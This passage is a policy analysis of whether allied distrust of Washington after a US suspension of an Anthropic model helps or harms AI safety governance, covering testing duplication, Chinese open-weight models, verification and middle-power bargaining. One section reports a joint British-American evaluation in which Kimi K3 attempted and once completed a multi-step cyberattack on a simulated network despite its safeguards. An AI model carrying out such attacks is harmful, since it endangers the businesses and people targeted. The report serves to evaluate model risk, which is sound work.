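Duplication is a problem mainly because experts are scarce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two researchers at the University of Surrey, puts the cost of a national programme for testing models and training staff at tens of millions of dollars a year, which most allies can afford. But *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, says that developers in France have very few chances to design or evaluate frontier models. If every ally builds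 a full testing team, they will all be recruiting from the same small group.

Under Secretary Helberg's main objection to digital sovereignty in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* is duplication. Helberg imagines forty governments each pledging a sovereign cloud and a sovereign model, then spending billions on copies of what the others are building. The result would be "a kind of synchronized mediocrity". Helberg wants countries to buy what trusted partners already do well and put their effort into inventing something new. Helberg cites 5G, where American companies bought network equipment from allies and concentrated on cloud services and software.

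Reiners treats the essay as a reply to Europe, but its stated target is the United Nations' support for national AI industries, and it mentions neither Europe nor AI safety. Its economic argument also applies poorly to testing. Forty similar chatbots may be a waste, but a second test of a dangerous model can catch a mistake in the first. Defenders of the pessimistic view can answer that a second test is worth much less if the two teams never compare methods, and governments that have stopped sharing results can't compare them. Helberg's 5G example is also weak because it assumes the trust that Europeans say they have lost. The United States presumably did not expect its allies to cut off the equipment.

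If countries set separate standards, labs would receive conflicting demands, such as different definitions of a dangerous capability or different thresholds for reporting one. Different rules alone would not show that distrust was the cause, since countries had reasons to regulate differently long before they distrusted Washington. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports Leicht's view that middle powers' domestic rules never did much to restrain frontier development. If Leicht is right, diverging rules would do less harm than the pessimists fear.

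### More frontier developers

The suspension united European leaders in calling for frontier models of their own, according to Semafor. The French council wants France and the EU to reserve part of their publicly funded computing capacity for frontier research. It cites independence, talent and competitiveness, but these reasons don't link the proposal to safety. The usual argument for a link is that a lab will shorten its tests if it fears being overtaken, and that each new competitor adds to this fear.

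European competitors may never get close enough to the frontier to be seen as a threat. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 AI processors each, while Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

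A developer behind the frontier can still add to the danger. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. After two years, the same performance takes an eighth as much, so a determined state can always build a model that matches an older frontier model. If the older model could find and exploit software flaws, the new one could too, and it might come from a lab with less experience of safeguards.

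But that reply changes the claim from "the leaders will race harder" to "dangerous models will come from more places." The original claim would need evidence that a leading lab had cut its testing because of an allied competitor. Such evidence seems unlikely to turn up soon, because American labs have each other and the Chinese to worry about.

### Chinese models that no supplier can recall

Major European companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in November 2026 that the British financial company Revolut had replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. About 2,000 engineers use it by default, and Revolut says its AI costs for this work fell by almost 90%. Xinhua also cites a French report that Orange, Renault and Siemens use Chinese models alongside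 Western ones. China has an interest in publicizing such cases, but they are consistent with the wider market, where four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

The June suspension gave buyers a new reason to want open models. An article from CEPA, the think tank that published Reiners, says "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on using one. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also says that countries which fear an American cut-off may turn to China. Both pieces are about who will supply the world's AI, but a model that its supplier cannot withdraw is also a problem for safety. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and bring it back with a new filter, but Moonshot could not do the same for copies of Kimi K3 that others had downloaded. Each user would decide whether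 to install a fix, and some could train the safeguards out.

The joint British and American test illustrates the stakes. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 also failed all 41 attempts to take full control of a target through a browser flaw, while the best models succeeded about 20 times. Its capabilities were well short of the frontier in July 2026, but it could already attack a small, badly defended business once someone had given it a way in.

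Many firms would choose these models anyway, which weakens the argument. A million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about fourteen times as much (Gordon 2026, in Fortune). Interest in Chinese models also predates the suspension. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang) describes an August 2025 survey in which 87% of EU respondents and 71% of Americans were willing to adopt them, although more than half in both places would use them only on servers outside China's control. Americans had little reason to fear that their own government would cut them off, so something else must explain most of their interest.

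Distrust may affect what governments permit more than what firms buy. Reiners points out that Europe had only recently caught up with the United States in recognizing the security risks of Chinese technology. A government that sees Chinese models as a backup in case American supply fails will be reluctant to restrict them, even if its own testers find them unsafe. The clearest confirmation would be an ally refusing to join a restriction on a dangerous open model and citing unreliable American supply as the reason.

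Open weights do help evaluators, who can test them without the developer's permission. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). UK AISI has measured how far such models trail the frontier in cyber tasks. Adoption could therefore lead to more testing, although a released model could not be withdrawn after a bad result.

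Allies also cannot rely on a steady supply of Chinese models. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) cites reports that China is considering export controls on its most advanced models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open models too. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the means to run them. That would protect them from restrictions by either country, but it would also create more copies that cannot be recalled.

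### Safety restrictions as coercion

If allies stopped believing American warnings, they would lose the main reason for joint governance, which is agreement that some models are dangerous. The French council comes close to rejecting those warnings. It attributes talk of catastrophic AI risk to a strategy by large technology companies, which call their products too dangerous for others to possess in order to keep control and revenue and hold back competitors. It also says the June order deliberately targeted non-Americans as part of the technological containment of China. The European Commission protested in the language of a trade dispute, saying the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

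On the evidence so far, the French reading of the June order is probably wrong. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that the order named no target. Reiners blames the choice of legal tool rather than any plan to cut Europe off, as does an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Allies had no way to be sure of that at the time. Commerce's letter did not explain the danger even to Anthropic, and a government that cannot examine the evidence cannot easily tell a real warning from a pretext. Joint testing can make this easier. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying officials about Chinese open models while Washington was reportedly considering limits on them. A European minister could easily have dismissed an American report on Kimi K3 as protectionism, but one that British evaluators helped to produce is harder to dismiss.

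The French note is also weaker evidence of allied distrust than it first appears. The council says the companies' strategy was already central to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, so its suspicion doesn't come from the June order alone, and it is largely a suspicion of companies. The council also complains that hostility to open models makes independent audits harder. It seems to want more scrutiny of AI, by people it trusts. This step in the argument would have much better support if an ally kept using a model after an American warning that the ally's own testers later confirmed.

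### An allied project led by Washington

Allied distrust would do the most damage to the closest forms of cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Unlike Reiners and Helberg, Belfield writes directly about safety. A joint project with a clear lead would face less pressure to race and could take the time to test its models properly. Several governments would also have to share and discuss evidence before a risky decision, which would make a reckless one less likely.

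Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. In Belfield's judgement, the partnership ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility.

The terms are demanding for allies. They would help pay for computing clusters in the United States, guarded by American national security services. Washington would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting them. The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow one generation of models at a time, so members could build trust before committing more. Later, it might buy most or all of the most advanced chips, leaving members few other places to train a frontier model. They could withdraw, but the clusters would stay in the United States. Belfield mentions a discouraging precedent, the Manhattan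 Project, in which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

Members could use the finished model through a central service, which Washington could shut off. Allies would need less trust in Washington if licensed bodies in each country held the weights instead. Local control would protect them from a sudden cut-off, but it would create more places where someone could steal the model. In an assurance game, local control would reduce the harm of betrayal without making betrayal less likely.

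### A guarantee of access

Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee its allies access to American AI. Reiners argues that fear of a kill switch, even if overblown, drives European policy and damages the American plan for a Western supply chain that can compete with China's. Reiners notes that the administration has already accepted similar reasoning about China. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips because it thought tight controls would only win customers for Huawei.

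This argument is about markets and alliances and doesn't cover shared tests or incident reports. If it is right, though, a guarantee would help with several of the five steps. Allies would need Chinese models less as insurance, and their testers could report a jailbreak without fearing that they would lose access to the model.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such promises can ever be fully believed. They point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built although the United States already offered GPS, and think AI is a harder case because private companies own the models. Recent US policy supports their doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access under its controls on AI chips and model weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations had taken effect. Woodward and Rogoyski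 still recommend negotiated guarantees, alongside open models and domestic computing capacity.

A narrower promise, to exempt allied governments' evaluators from any future suspension, might be easier to believe. The United States would give up little, since those evaluators could help check the repair. Allies would find out whether Washington had kept its word the next time it suspended a model.

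## The case that distrust pushes allies towards stronger safety governance

In the optimistic view, a government that doubts American promises will try to rely on them less, rather than ask for better ones as Reiners recommends. Where a government that trusted a frontier lab would accept its safety report, a distrustful one would hire its own evaluators, pass laws that let them demand information, and look for technical ways to check what the lab and its home government are doing. These checks would make joint governance less dependent on assurances from labs and governments.

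### The argument from verification

A small calculation shows how a loss of trust can make testing worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a lab's yearly safety report is right, L the harm to a country that relies on a wrong one, and d the chance that the country's own tests would catch the mistake in time. A testing programme that costs c a year is worth having when

d(1−q)L > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that relying on a wrong report from a lab would cost a government €1 billion, and that a testing programme costing €20 million a year would catch half of all mistakes. A government that is 99% sure the report is right expects testing to save it €5 million a year, so it doesn't set up the programme. A government that is 90% sure expects to save €50 million a year, so it does, even though the lab may be equally honest in both cases.

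Verification can also make agreements possible between governments that don't trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to arms control, where extreme shared dangers led even rivals to cooperate. It argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that others are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification allows meaningful coordination despite substantial distrust. In the assurance game, a check that exposes a defector early reduces the loss from betrayal, so cooperation requires less trust. Both papers focus on rival powers. Allies have less to hide from one another, so verification should be easier for them.

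Rules based on checking should also survive a change of government better than those based on goodwill. The Trump administration could withdraw the preferential access to chips that its predecessor had given close allies, but no American president can repeal another country's testing law or dismiss its evaluators. A hostile president could stop cooperating with those evaluators, but they could still test any AI systems they could access.

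Allied governments have built testing bodies, though distrust of Washington doesn't explain most of them. UK AISI and the International Network both predate the disputes of 2025 and 2026. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as countries that have set up institutes since the network began. These countries have very different relations with the United States, so worry about AI itself is a likelier motive. Distrust might still affect how much money and legal power these bodies receive.

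British policy in April 2026 only partly supports the view that distrust pushes allies towards stronger safety governance. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other countries wanted British expertise after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Britain had that expertise partly because an American lab had given it access. Kendall added that the plan should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States.

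### Franklin's argument from the Atlantic rift

Covi Franklin (2026) linked distrust to safety more directly in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The essay appeared in February 2026, soon after the Greenland dispute and four months before the Anthropic order. Franklin starts from the race between the United States and China to build AI that equals or surpasses human abilities. If the United States won, Franklin argues, China would probably hurry to catch up rather than stop, and hurried development is most likely to produce a system that nobody controls. A safe American system would not guarantee protection against a dangerous one built elsewhere, so some basic rules have to cover every country. But when Franklin wrote, American and Chinese officials had not followed up their one formal round of talks on AI safety, held in Geneva in May 2024.

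The rift may change how China sees America's allies. Franklin thinks Beijing had good reason to distrust Britain on any strategic subject after 2021, when Britain joined AUKUS, a security pact with Australia and the United States. An ally that openly quarrels with Washington has more room for a real dialogue with China. Franklin doesn't expect China to treat Britain or the EU as friends, and doesn't think they should want that.

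Franklin proposes that middle powers replace voluntary commitments with binding rules for every lab that operates in their territory, including duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. Labs want access to these markets, so they would adopt the rules regardless of what the US and Chinese governments thought of them. Middle powers would also act as go-betweens, setting up procedures for all sides to prepare for and respond to AI incidents and to agree on early signs that the danger was becoming too great.

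Only the go-between role really depends on the rift. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, when relations with Washington were much better. A quarrel may make such laws easier to defend, since ministers who expect no reward for deferring to Washington have less reason to soften them. It may also bring more American pressure against them. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the US Embassy warned Britain that new technology rules would burden American firms.

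Franklin admits that the United States might ignore all of this and that the whole argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope", but offers some reasons to try anyway. Rules that China accepted would help safety-minded American companies such as Anthropic argue that caution doesn't ruin competitiveness. Practical cooperation might also reduce talk of a race. And a president elected in 2028 who wanted to repair alliances might join a system that other major countries were already using. This last reason seems the strongest, because it doesn't require the present administration to change its mind.

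### What Carney said at Davos

Franklin took the term "middle powers" from a speech that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave in Davos on 20 January 2026. Carney described "a rupture, not a transition", in which great powers use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others (transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026*, 2026). He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state does so from weakness and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. He argued that middle powers had to act together because countries excluded from negotiations would be exploited.

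Parts of the speech fit the argument from verification well. Carney expected allies to hedge, and said that investing in resilience together would be cheaper than each country building its own fortress. He wanted middle powers to apply the same standards to allies and rivals, which for AI would mean testing an American model as strictly as a Chinese one.

Carney did not say so himself. He listed AI among the sectors in which Canada was speeding up investment, and his one sentence on AI cooperation said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies). That sentence was about supply, and the speech didn't mention testing, AI incidents or the dangers of AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, took up the sentence in a proposal for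 Britain and Canada to put AI to practical use faster.

Others tried to turn the speech into safety policy. On 16 June, four days after the Anthropic order, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted middle powers to form a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser complained that Davos had led to little and said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. At the G7 summit that week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

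By November, Carney was talking about AI safety. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he proposed that governments begin by finding ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance. The Canadian account of their meeting did not name a body to do the work or give a timetable.

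Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. The June suspension counts against this, since the Commerce Department overruled one of the most powerful of those firms with a single letter. Still, it seems that a coalition of middle powers would have to deal with the labs and Washington at once.

### Money for industry and money for testing

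Distrust could make allies spend heavily on AI without making anyone safer. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm. For example, it has invested in the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) groups what middle powers have done into supply-chain leverage, sovereign models, adoption and talent. Safety testing isn't among the categories, although a study of how countries can keep their influence might well leave it out.

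Canada fits the optimists' argument poorly. In November, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, an interview with Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, described the country as having chosen sovereign capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues over comprehensive AI legislation. So the government that spoke most bluntly about the rupture gave up the kind of general law that would best serve Franklin's purpose, though its targeted laws could still impose some of the same duties.

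Defenders of this case can reply that budgets are misleading because testing is cheap. At the cost Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, 1% of the public money for gigafactories could pay for a national testing programme for a few years. Industrial spending can also supply the computing power and engineers that evaluators need. Brookings includes testing among the things middle powers could pool, and dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

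Subsidies could support safety work, but only if a government chooses to spend the 1%. A government that owns part of a national AI company may also become less keen to regulate it strictly. So far, distrust has clearly encouraged industrial policy, but the governments with the best testing bodies wanted them anyway.

### Whether China would see independent governments

China has an interest in the rift. In January, Associated Press' *China's Xi Jinping and Canada's Mark Carney seek new chapter in relations* (2026) reported that Beijing hoped Trump's pressure would make allies such as Canada less aligned with the United States. But China could encourage such a split and still doubt that it was real. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* describes a Chinese academic who thinks European technological sovereignty may prove an "illusion" and advises Beijing to make its products indispensable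 to middle powers while Trump is in office. A government that followed this advice would try to sell to Europe and have little use for it as a mediator.

Formal ties also make the allies look aligned with the United States. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, which do not include Britain, Canada, Japan or any EU country. Kenya is the only country in both this organization and the International Network. Washington may want to keep the groups separate. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter stating that countries in Pax Silica cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether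 it sent the letter, but the wording could also cover a group of only middle powers.

Even successful safety cooperation with Washington can damage an ally's standing as a go-between. Officials in Beijing may have noticed that Britain was helping the US government find the limits of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in the joint test.

The United States and China also had less need of a go-between once they began to talk directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These agreements are close to what Franklin wanted middle powers to arrange.

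The U.S.-China channel may still leave allies something to do. Shortly before the November talks, neither Washington nor Beijing had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines which joint research would be least likely to spread dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information, and finds verification methods and shared protocols promising. For the EU and China, an interview with Tom Abram published by the Swedish think tank ISDP (2026) identifies technical safety and the labelling of AI-generated content as possible areas of agreement, despite deep differences over the authority of the state.

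For this kind of work, China would have to believe that Britain or the EU had its own reasons for doing it and would not pass everything on to Washington, but it would not have to consider either of them neutral. This role is more modest and more plausible than the one Franklin describes.

### When the inspected party controls access

In the calculation above, distrust makes testing more valuable by lowering q. But d, the chance that a test catches a mistake, depends heavily on access, which the lab and the US government control. If they give evaluators only the access a customer gets and d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the government that is 90% sure of the lab expects testing to save €10 million, which no longer covers the programme's €20 million cost. An ally could therefore become more distrustful and still have less reason to test if its access were restricted.

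Research on verification doesn't remove this difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers ways to confirm that model evaluation results are authentic, but it assumes substantial political will among the major powers. Its methods would replace trust between governments that had already agreed to some inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) deals with states that cannot find an inspector they all trust and refuse to open their laboratories to one another. It proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would confirm compliance with a rule while keeping other information private, and could also enforce the rule. But American companies design most of the chips, so an ally that doubts Washington would need some way to examine the mechanism itself.

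The optimists' best answer is to make access a condition of sale. A lab can turn down a request from UK AISI with few consequences, but it could lose a market if it refuses a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office. A sceptical government can also take secrecy as a bad sign and restrict the model, because a lab with good test results has a strong reason to show them.

Neither part of this answer works well if Washington, rather than the lab, refuses. The lab may be willing to cooperate, in which case the refusal is little evidence about its model. A threat to ban the model also has no force when the US government has already stopped the lab from supplying it.

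## The case that allied bargaining power matters more than trust

The pessimistic and optimistic views both assume that allies' opinion of Washington affects how safely companies build AI. Anton Leicht, who researches the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks their opinion matters much less than what they can offer or withhold. Governments without frontier models have few ways to influence the companies that build them, so an American lab could refuse a trusting ally's request to slow down as easily as a suspicious one's. To get safer models, allies would need something that Washington or the labs want and a credible way to trade it.

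### Why an ally's opinion may change little

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published in March 2025, Leicht argued that allied governments had "no leverage and no technocratic edge". The US government could already regulate its labs at home if it wanted to. It might want military bases or intelligence from its allies, but it didn't want them to do more about AI, least of all to regulate it. Allied governments also cared less about AI than the two powers they hoped to restrain, and knew less about it. Leicht therefore rejected the view that international AI governance was a coordination problem, in which every country would accept a well-designed agreement.

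This is a disagreement about payoffs. The assurance game assumes that both sides would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner (R > T). If Washington would rather stay unbound while its allies accept limits, its T is larger than its R, and it will hold back however much they trust it. Allies then have to change its payoffs. Suppose they threaten a penalty that would cost the United States H, and Washington puts the chance that they would carry it out at k. It has reason to agree only when

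kH > T − R.

A given amount of bargaining power probably gets allies much more access than safety, because labs earn money when allies use their models, while serious safety commitments slow the labs down. As a hypothetical example, if allies threatened to impose $20 billion in losses and Washington saw a 10% chance that they would do it, avoiding the threat would be worth $2 billion. That would be enough to get a guarantee of access that cost the United States $1 billion in lost freedom of action, but not to delay a new model if the delay cost $10 billion.

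Two events fit this account. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on exports of chips and model weights put EU members in different tiers, but Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* found that the affected governments had hardly reacted. The United Arab Emirates, outside the favoured group, used its money and energy to negotiate a chip deal that the rule would have blocked, and the Trump administration then dropped the rule. In September 2026, Washington agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents with China, a rival that builds frontier models. Both countries got Washington's attention because of what they had, although the Emirates got chips and no safety promise.

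The agreement with China also suggests Leicht was somewhat too gloomy in 2025. He expected governments to agree only on narrow measures, and only in response to a crisis or a burden they could no longer bear. His model was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford a naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. He advised experts to keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer" for such a moment. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also suggests that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. If so, an ally's influence will depend partly on whether it has a usable proposal ready when the crisis comes.

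In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht applied the argument to people who campaign for AI safety in allied countries. He conceded that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which tells labs how to comply with the AI Act, implements the law well. But he expected little enforcement of any rule that became a real burden, because a lab could ask the US administration for help. He also doubted that the EU's disclosure duties added much to SB 53, a California law that makes large labs publish their safety frameworks. He argued that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had influenced companies abroad partly because officials settled it before it attracted much political attention, and that AI now attracts too much attention for that to work again.

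Leicht thinks the campaigns also do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and allied governments lose interest in advisers who want them to use scarce influence on a global cause. He would rather these governments prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, since a government that can't regulate the models has to pay for defences instead. That is useful safety work that doesn't need American consent, but it leaves frontier development to the Americans and Chinese.

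His case against European rules is much weaker when they are cheap to follow. A lab that already publishes a safety framework in California has little reason to start a trade dispute over sending a similar document to Brussels.

### Where Leicht changed his mind

Until June 2026, Leicht advised allies not to build their own frontier models. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* (December 2025) suggested that Germany would be easier to persuade if it could make industrial components with American AI in exchange for access to the best models. *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) set out a plan for buying frontier AI from abroad. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published the same month, argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in using AI in their governments and economies.

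The suspension of Fable 5 cast doubt on this advice. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the order, Leicht (2026) said that he and other sceptics had dismissed the idea of an allied frontier model "too readily". Like Reiners, he thought the order had a domestic motive and that nobody in Washington had seriously considered its effect on allies. But he found this more worrying than Reiners did, writing that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration".

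That sentence is a problem for anyone who wants to replace trust with bargaining power. Threats and offers work only on a government that notices what it stands to lose and acts on it. If American officials didn't think about allies at all when they wrote the June order, more allied leverage might not have changed it. Allies who bargain still need some confidence that Washington will at least pursue its own interests predictably.

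For the worst case, Leicht proposes an allied project that would cost about $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion would pay for about three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost about $65 billion, partly because researchers who left American labs would want compensation for the shares they gave up. Another $80 billion would go on what he calls "a package of bribes", such as electricity subsidies, to stop voters and industries from turning against the project. The rest would mainly go on buying existing AI companies, renting computing power until the new data centres were ready, and expanding the power supply. He thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch if things went well.

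The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project. Leicht doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they need American security guarantees. Washington could also refuse to let Nvidia sell the chips. To prevent this, the members would threaten to withhold machines and materials that American chip companies need, which he calls a "coercion shield". He told Reed in a 19 June interview for 80,000 Hours that no treasury would currently agree to pay its share, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. He still preferred to make allies useful to the American AI industry.

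The project would have both benefits and drawbacks for safety. Its members would have a frontier model they could test and control without anyone's permission, and perhaps a say in any agreement between Washington and Beijing. But they would also have joined the AI race. And Leicht acknowledges that the coercion shield would use up their strongest bargaining assets just to maintain their chip supply, so they would have little left to bargain with when demanding safer practices from American labs.

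### Trading sites and industrial data for access

The cheaper way for allies to gain bargaining power is to give American companies things they lack at home. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a small group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff, describes a Europe that talks about sovereignty for five years but builds no bargaining power. By 2029 the United States is rationing frontier AI by country, and two years later it demands control of ASML, Europe's one remaining important asset. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, the scenario came out two days before the June suspension, when a model was first blocked, three years earlier than in the scenario.

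The group wants Europe to let American companies build large data centres in Europe, under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. The EU would offer special economic zones, energy and quick permits. Juijn defended the plan in Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, saying that European ownership and sustainable power would be ideal but Europe had to make trade-offs. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that the plan gives up sovereignty, climate goals and labour laws on the basis of a chain of uncertain assumptions. The deal would also put American companies in charge of more of the infrastructure, although the threat in the scenario is an American government that can give those companies orders.

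Leicht has since added manufacturing to the offer. His essay "Alliance Engine" proposes that American labs supply the models and European manufacturers supply their data and production expertise. He now thinks that allies with manufacturing capacity could share in the growth from AI and gain influence over the American industry that came to depend on them. This was another change of mind, since he had once scorned "industrial AI" as a strategy. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, quotes the essay in order to attack it.

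Cristina Caffarra, an economist with long experience of competition cases, thinks the influence would run the other way. A model used inside a manufacturing company would take in the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins, on computers that an American company controls. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that bargaining power depends on outside options, meaning what each side could do if the deal fell through. A factory that has rebuilt its work around one model has hardly any outside options. She adds that long contracts rarely hold once circumstances change.

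Caffarra's precedent is the last generation of American platforms. European businesses that built on search engines and app stores expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps. But with two app stores and two million apps, no single developer mattered much to either store. A large manufacturer is in a better position than an app developer, since few others may have its data. It also has more alternatives, because open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier, as Caffarra points out. A firm that kept its systems able to run on several models would avoid much of the trap, and the German car industry would find that easier to do before it signed than afterwards.

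Caffarra and Leicht are arguing about who will get the profits, but the answer would also affect safety rules. Suppose a regulator finds that a model can help attackers break into power stations, and wants to suspend it until the lab fixes it. If suspending the model would stop thousands of factories, ministers will press the regulator to wait. Deep integration might give the lab a reason to listen to Europe, as Leicht hopes, but it would make suspension, Europe's most serious penalty, harder to use.

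### Supply chains as a threat

Forethought, a research organization, has published a plan that relies more openly on threats. Its premise is that American companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that allies will become almost powerless unless they act first. The plan calls for allies to help the United States compete with China and to insist on access to frontier models in return. If Washington refused, they would offer their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. The plan also suggests that allies obtain "kill switches", the means to destroy American data centres if the United States later broke its promise. It does not recommend building an allied frontier lab.

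This proposal, unlike most about leverage, includes demands about how AI behaves. Allies would ask for a pause or slowdown if the United States was heading for total dominance. They would also ask Washington to design superintelligence that would refuse to help crush other countries. The essay concedes that compliance with the second demand would be extremely hard to check, because the United States could retrain the system or build another. Inspectors would also have to judge whether Americans could ever take back control, which the essay compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. Its smaller demands look more practical. Allies could ask to see the documents that set out how AI in the US government should behave, and press for military AI that complies with international law.

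Threatening to side with China is a poor way for allies to get safety commitments. Carrying out the threat would strengthen the other leading competitor and probably speed up the race, which an ally worried about safety wants to avoid. Washington knows this, so k would be low. CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI’s Plumbing* adds that technology partnerships with China bring political dependence of their own, and calls turning to Beijing a "catastrophic mistake". The threat could also backfire before anyone carried it out, because American officials who thought an ally might soon side with China would have good reason to keep that ally's evaluators away from unreleased models.

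### What allies hold and what it could buy

Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe controls several chokepoints it could use to deter both the United States and China. Judith Dada's Economist article, as summarized by guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, lists what a wider coalition could combine, from Dutch lithography to Canadian and Norwegian energy. Both concern economic pressure or access to AI. The table adds rough judgements about safety.

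| Asset | Main holders | Use in bargaining for access | Use in bargaining for safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Strong, but costly to use | Weak |
| Memory chips and other chip-making equipment | South Korea, Japan | Strong, but costly to use | Weak |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, Australia, parts of the EU | Moderate until the company has built | Moderate until the company has built |
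| Industrial data | Germany and other manufacturing countries | Moderate until the firm has shared it | Very weak |
| Market access and regulation | EU above all | Weak | Moderate for tests and disclosure, weak for delays |
| Testing expertise | Britain above all | Moderate | Moderate, if Washington permits it |

ASML's lithography machines are the most famous source of allied leverage, but halting deliveries would first hurt the company's customers, such as TSMC, and the machines they already own would keep running for some time. A halt would slow the growth of computing power over several years, so it is a poor way to respond to a lab that wants to release an untested model next month. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly. Singh points out that the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from Cymer in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules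 reach some equipment made abroad with American technology. In January 2026 Leicht called using such leverage to halt AI development "economically suicidal".

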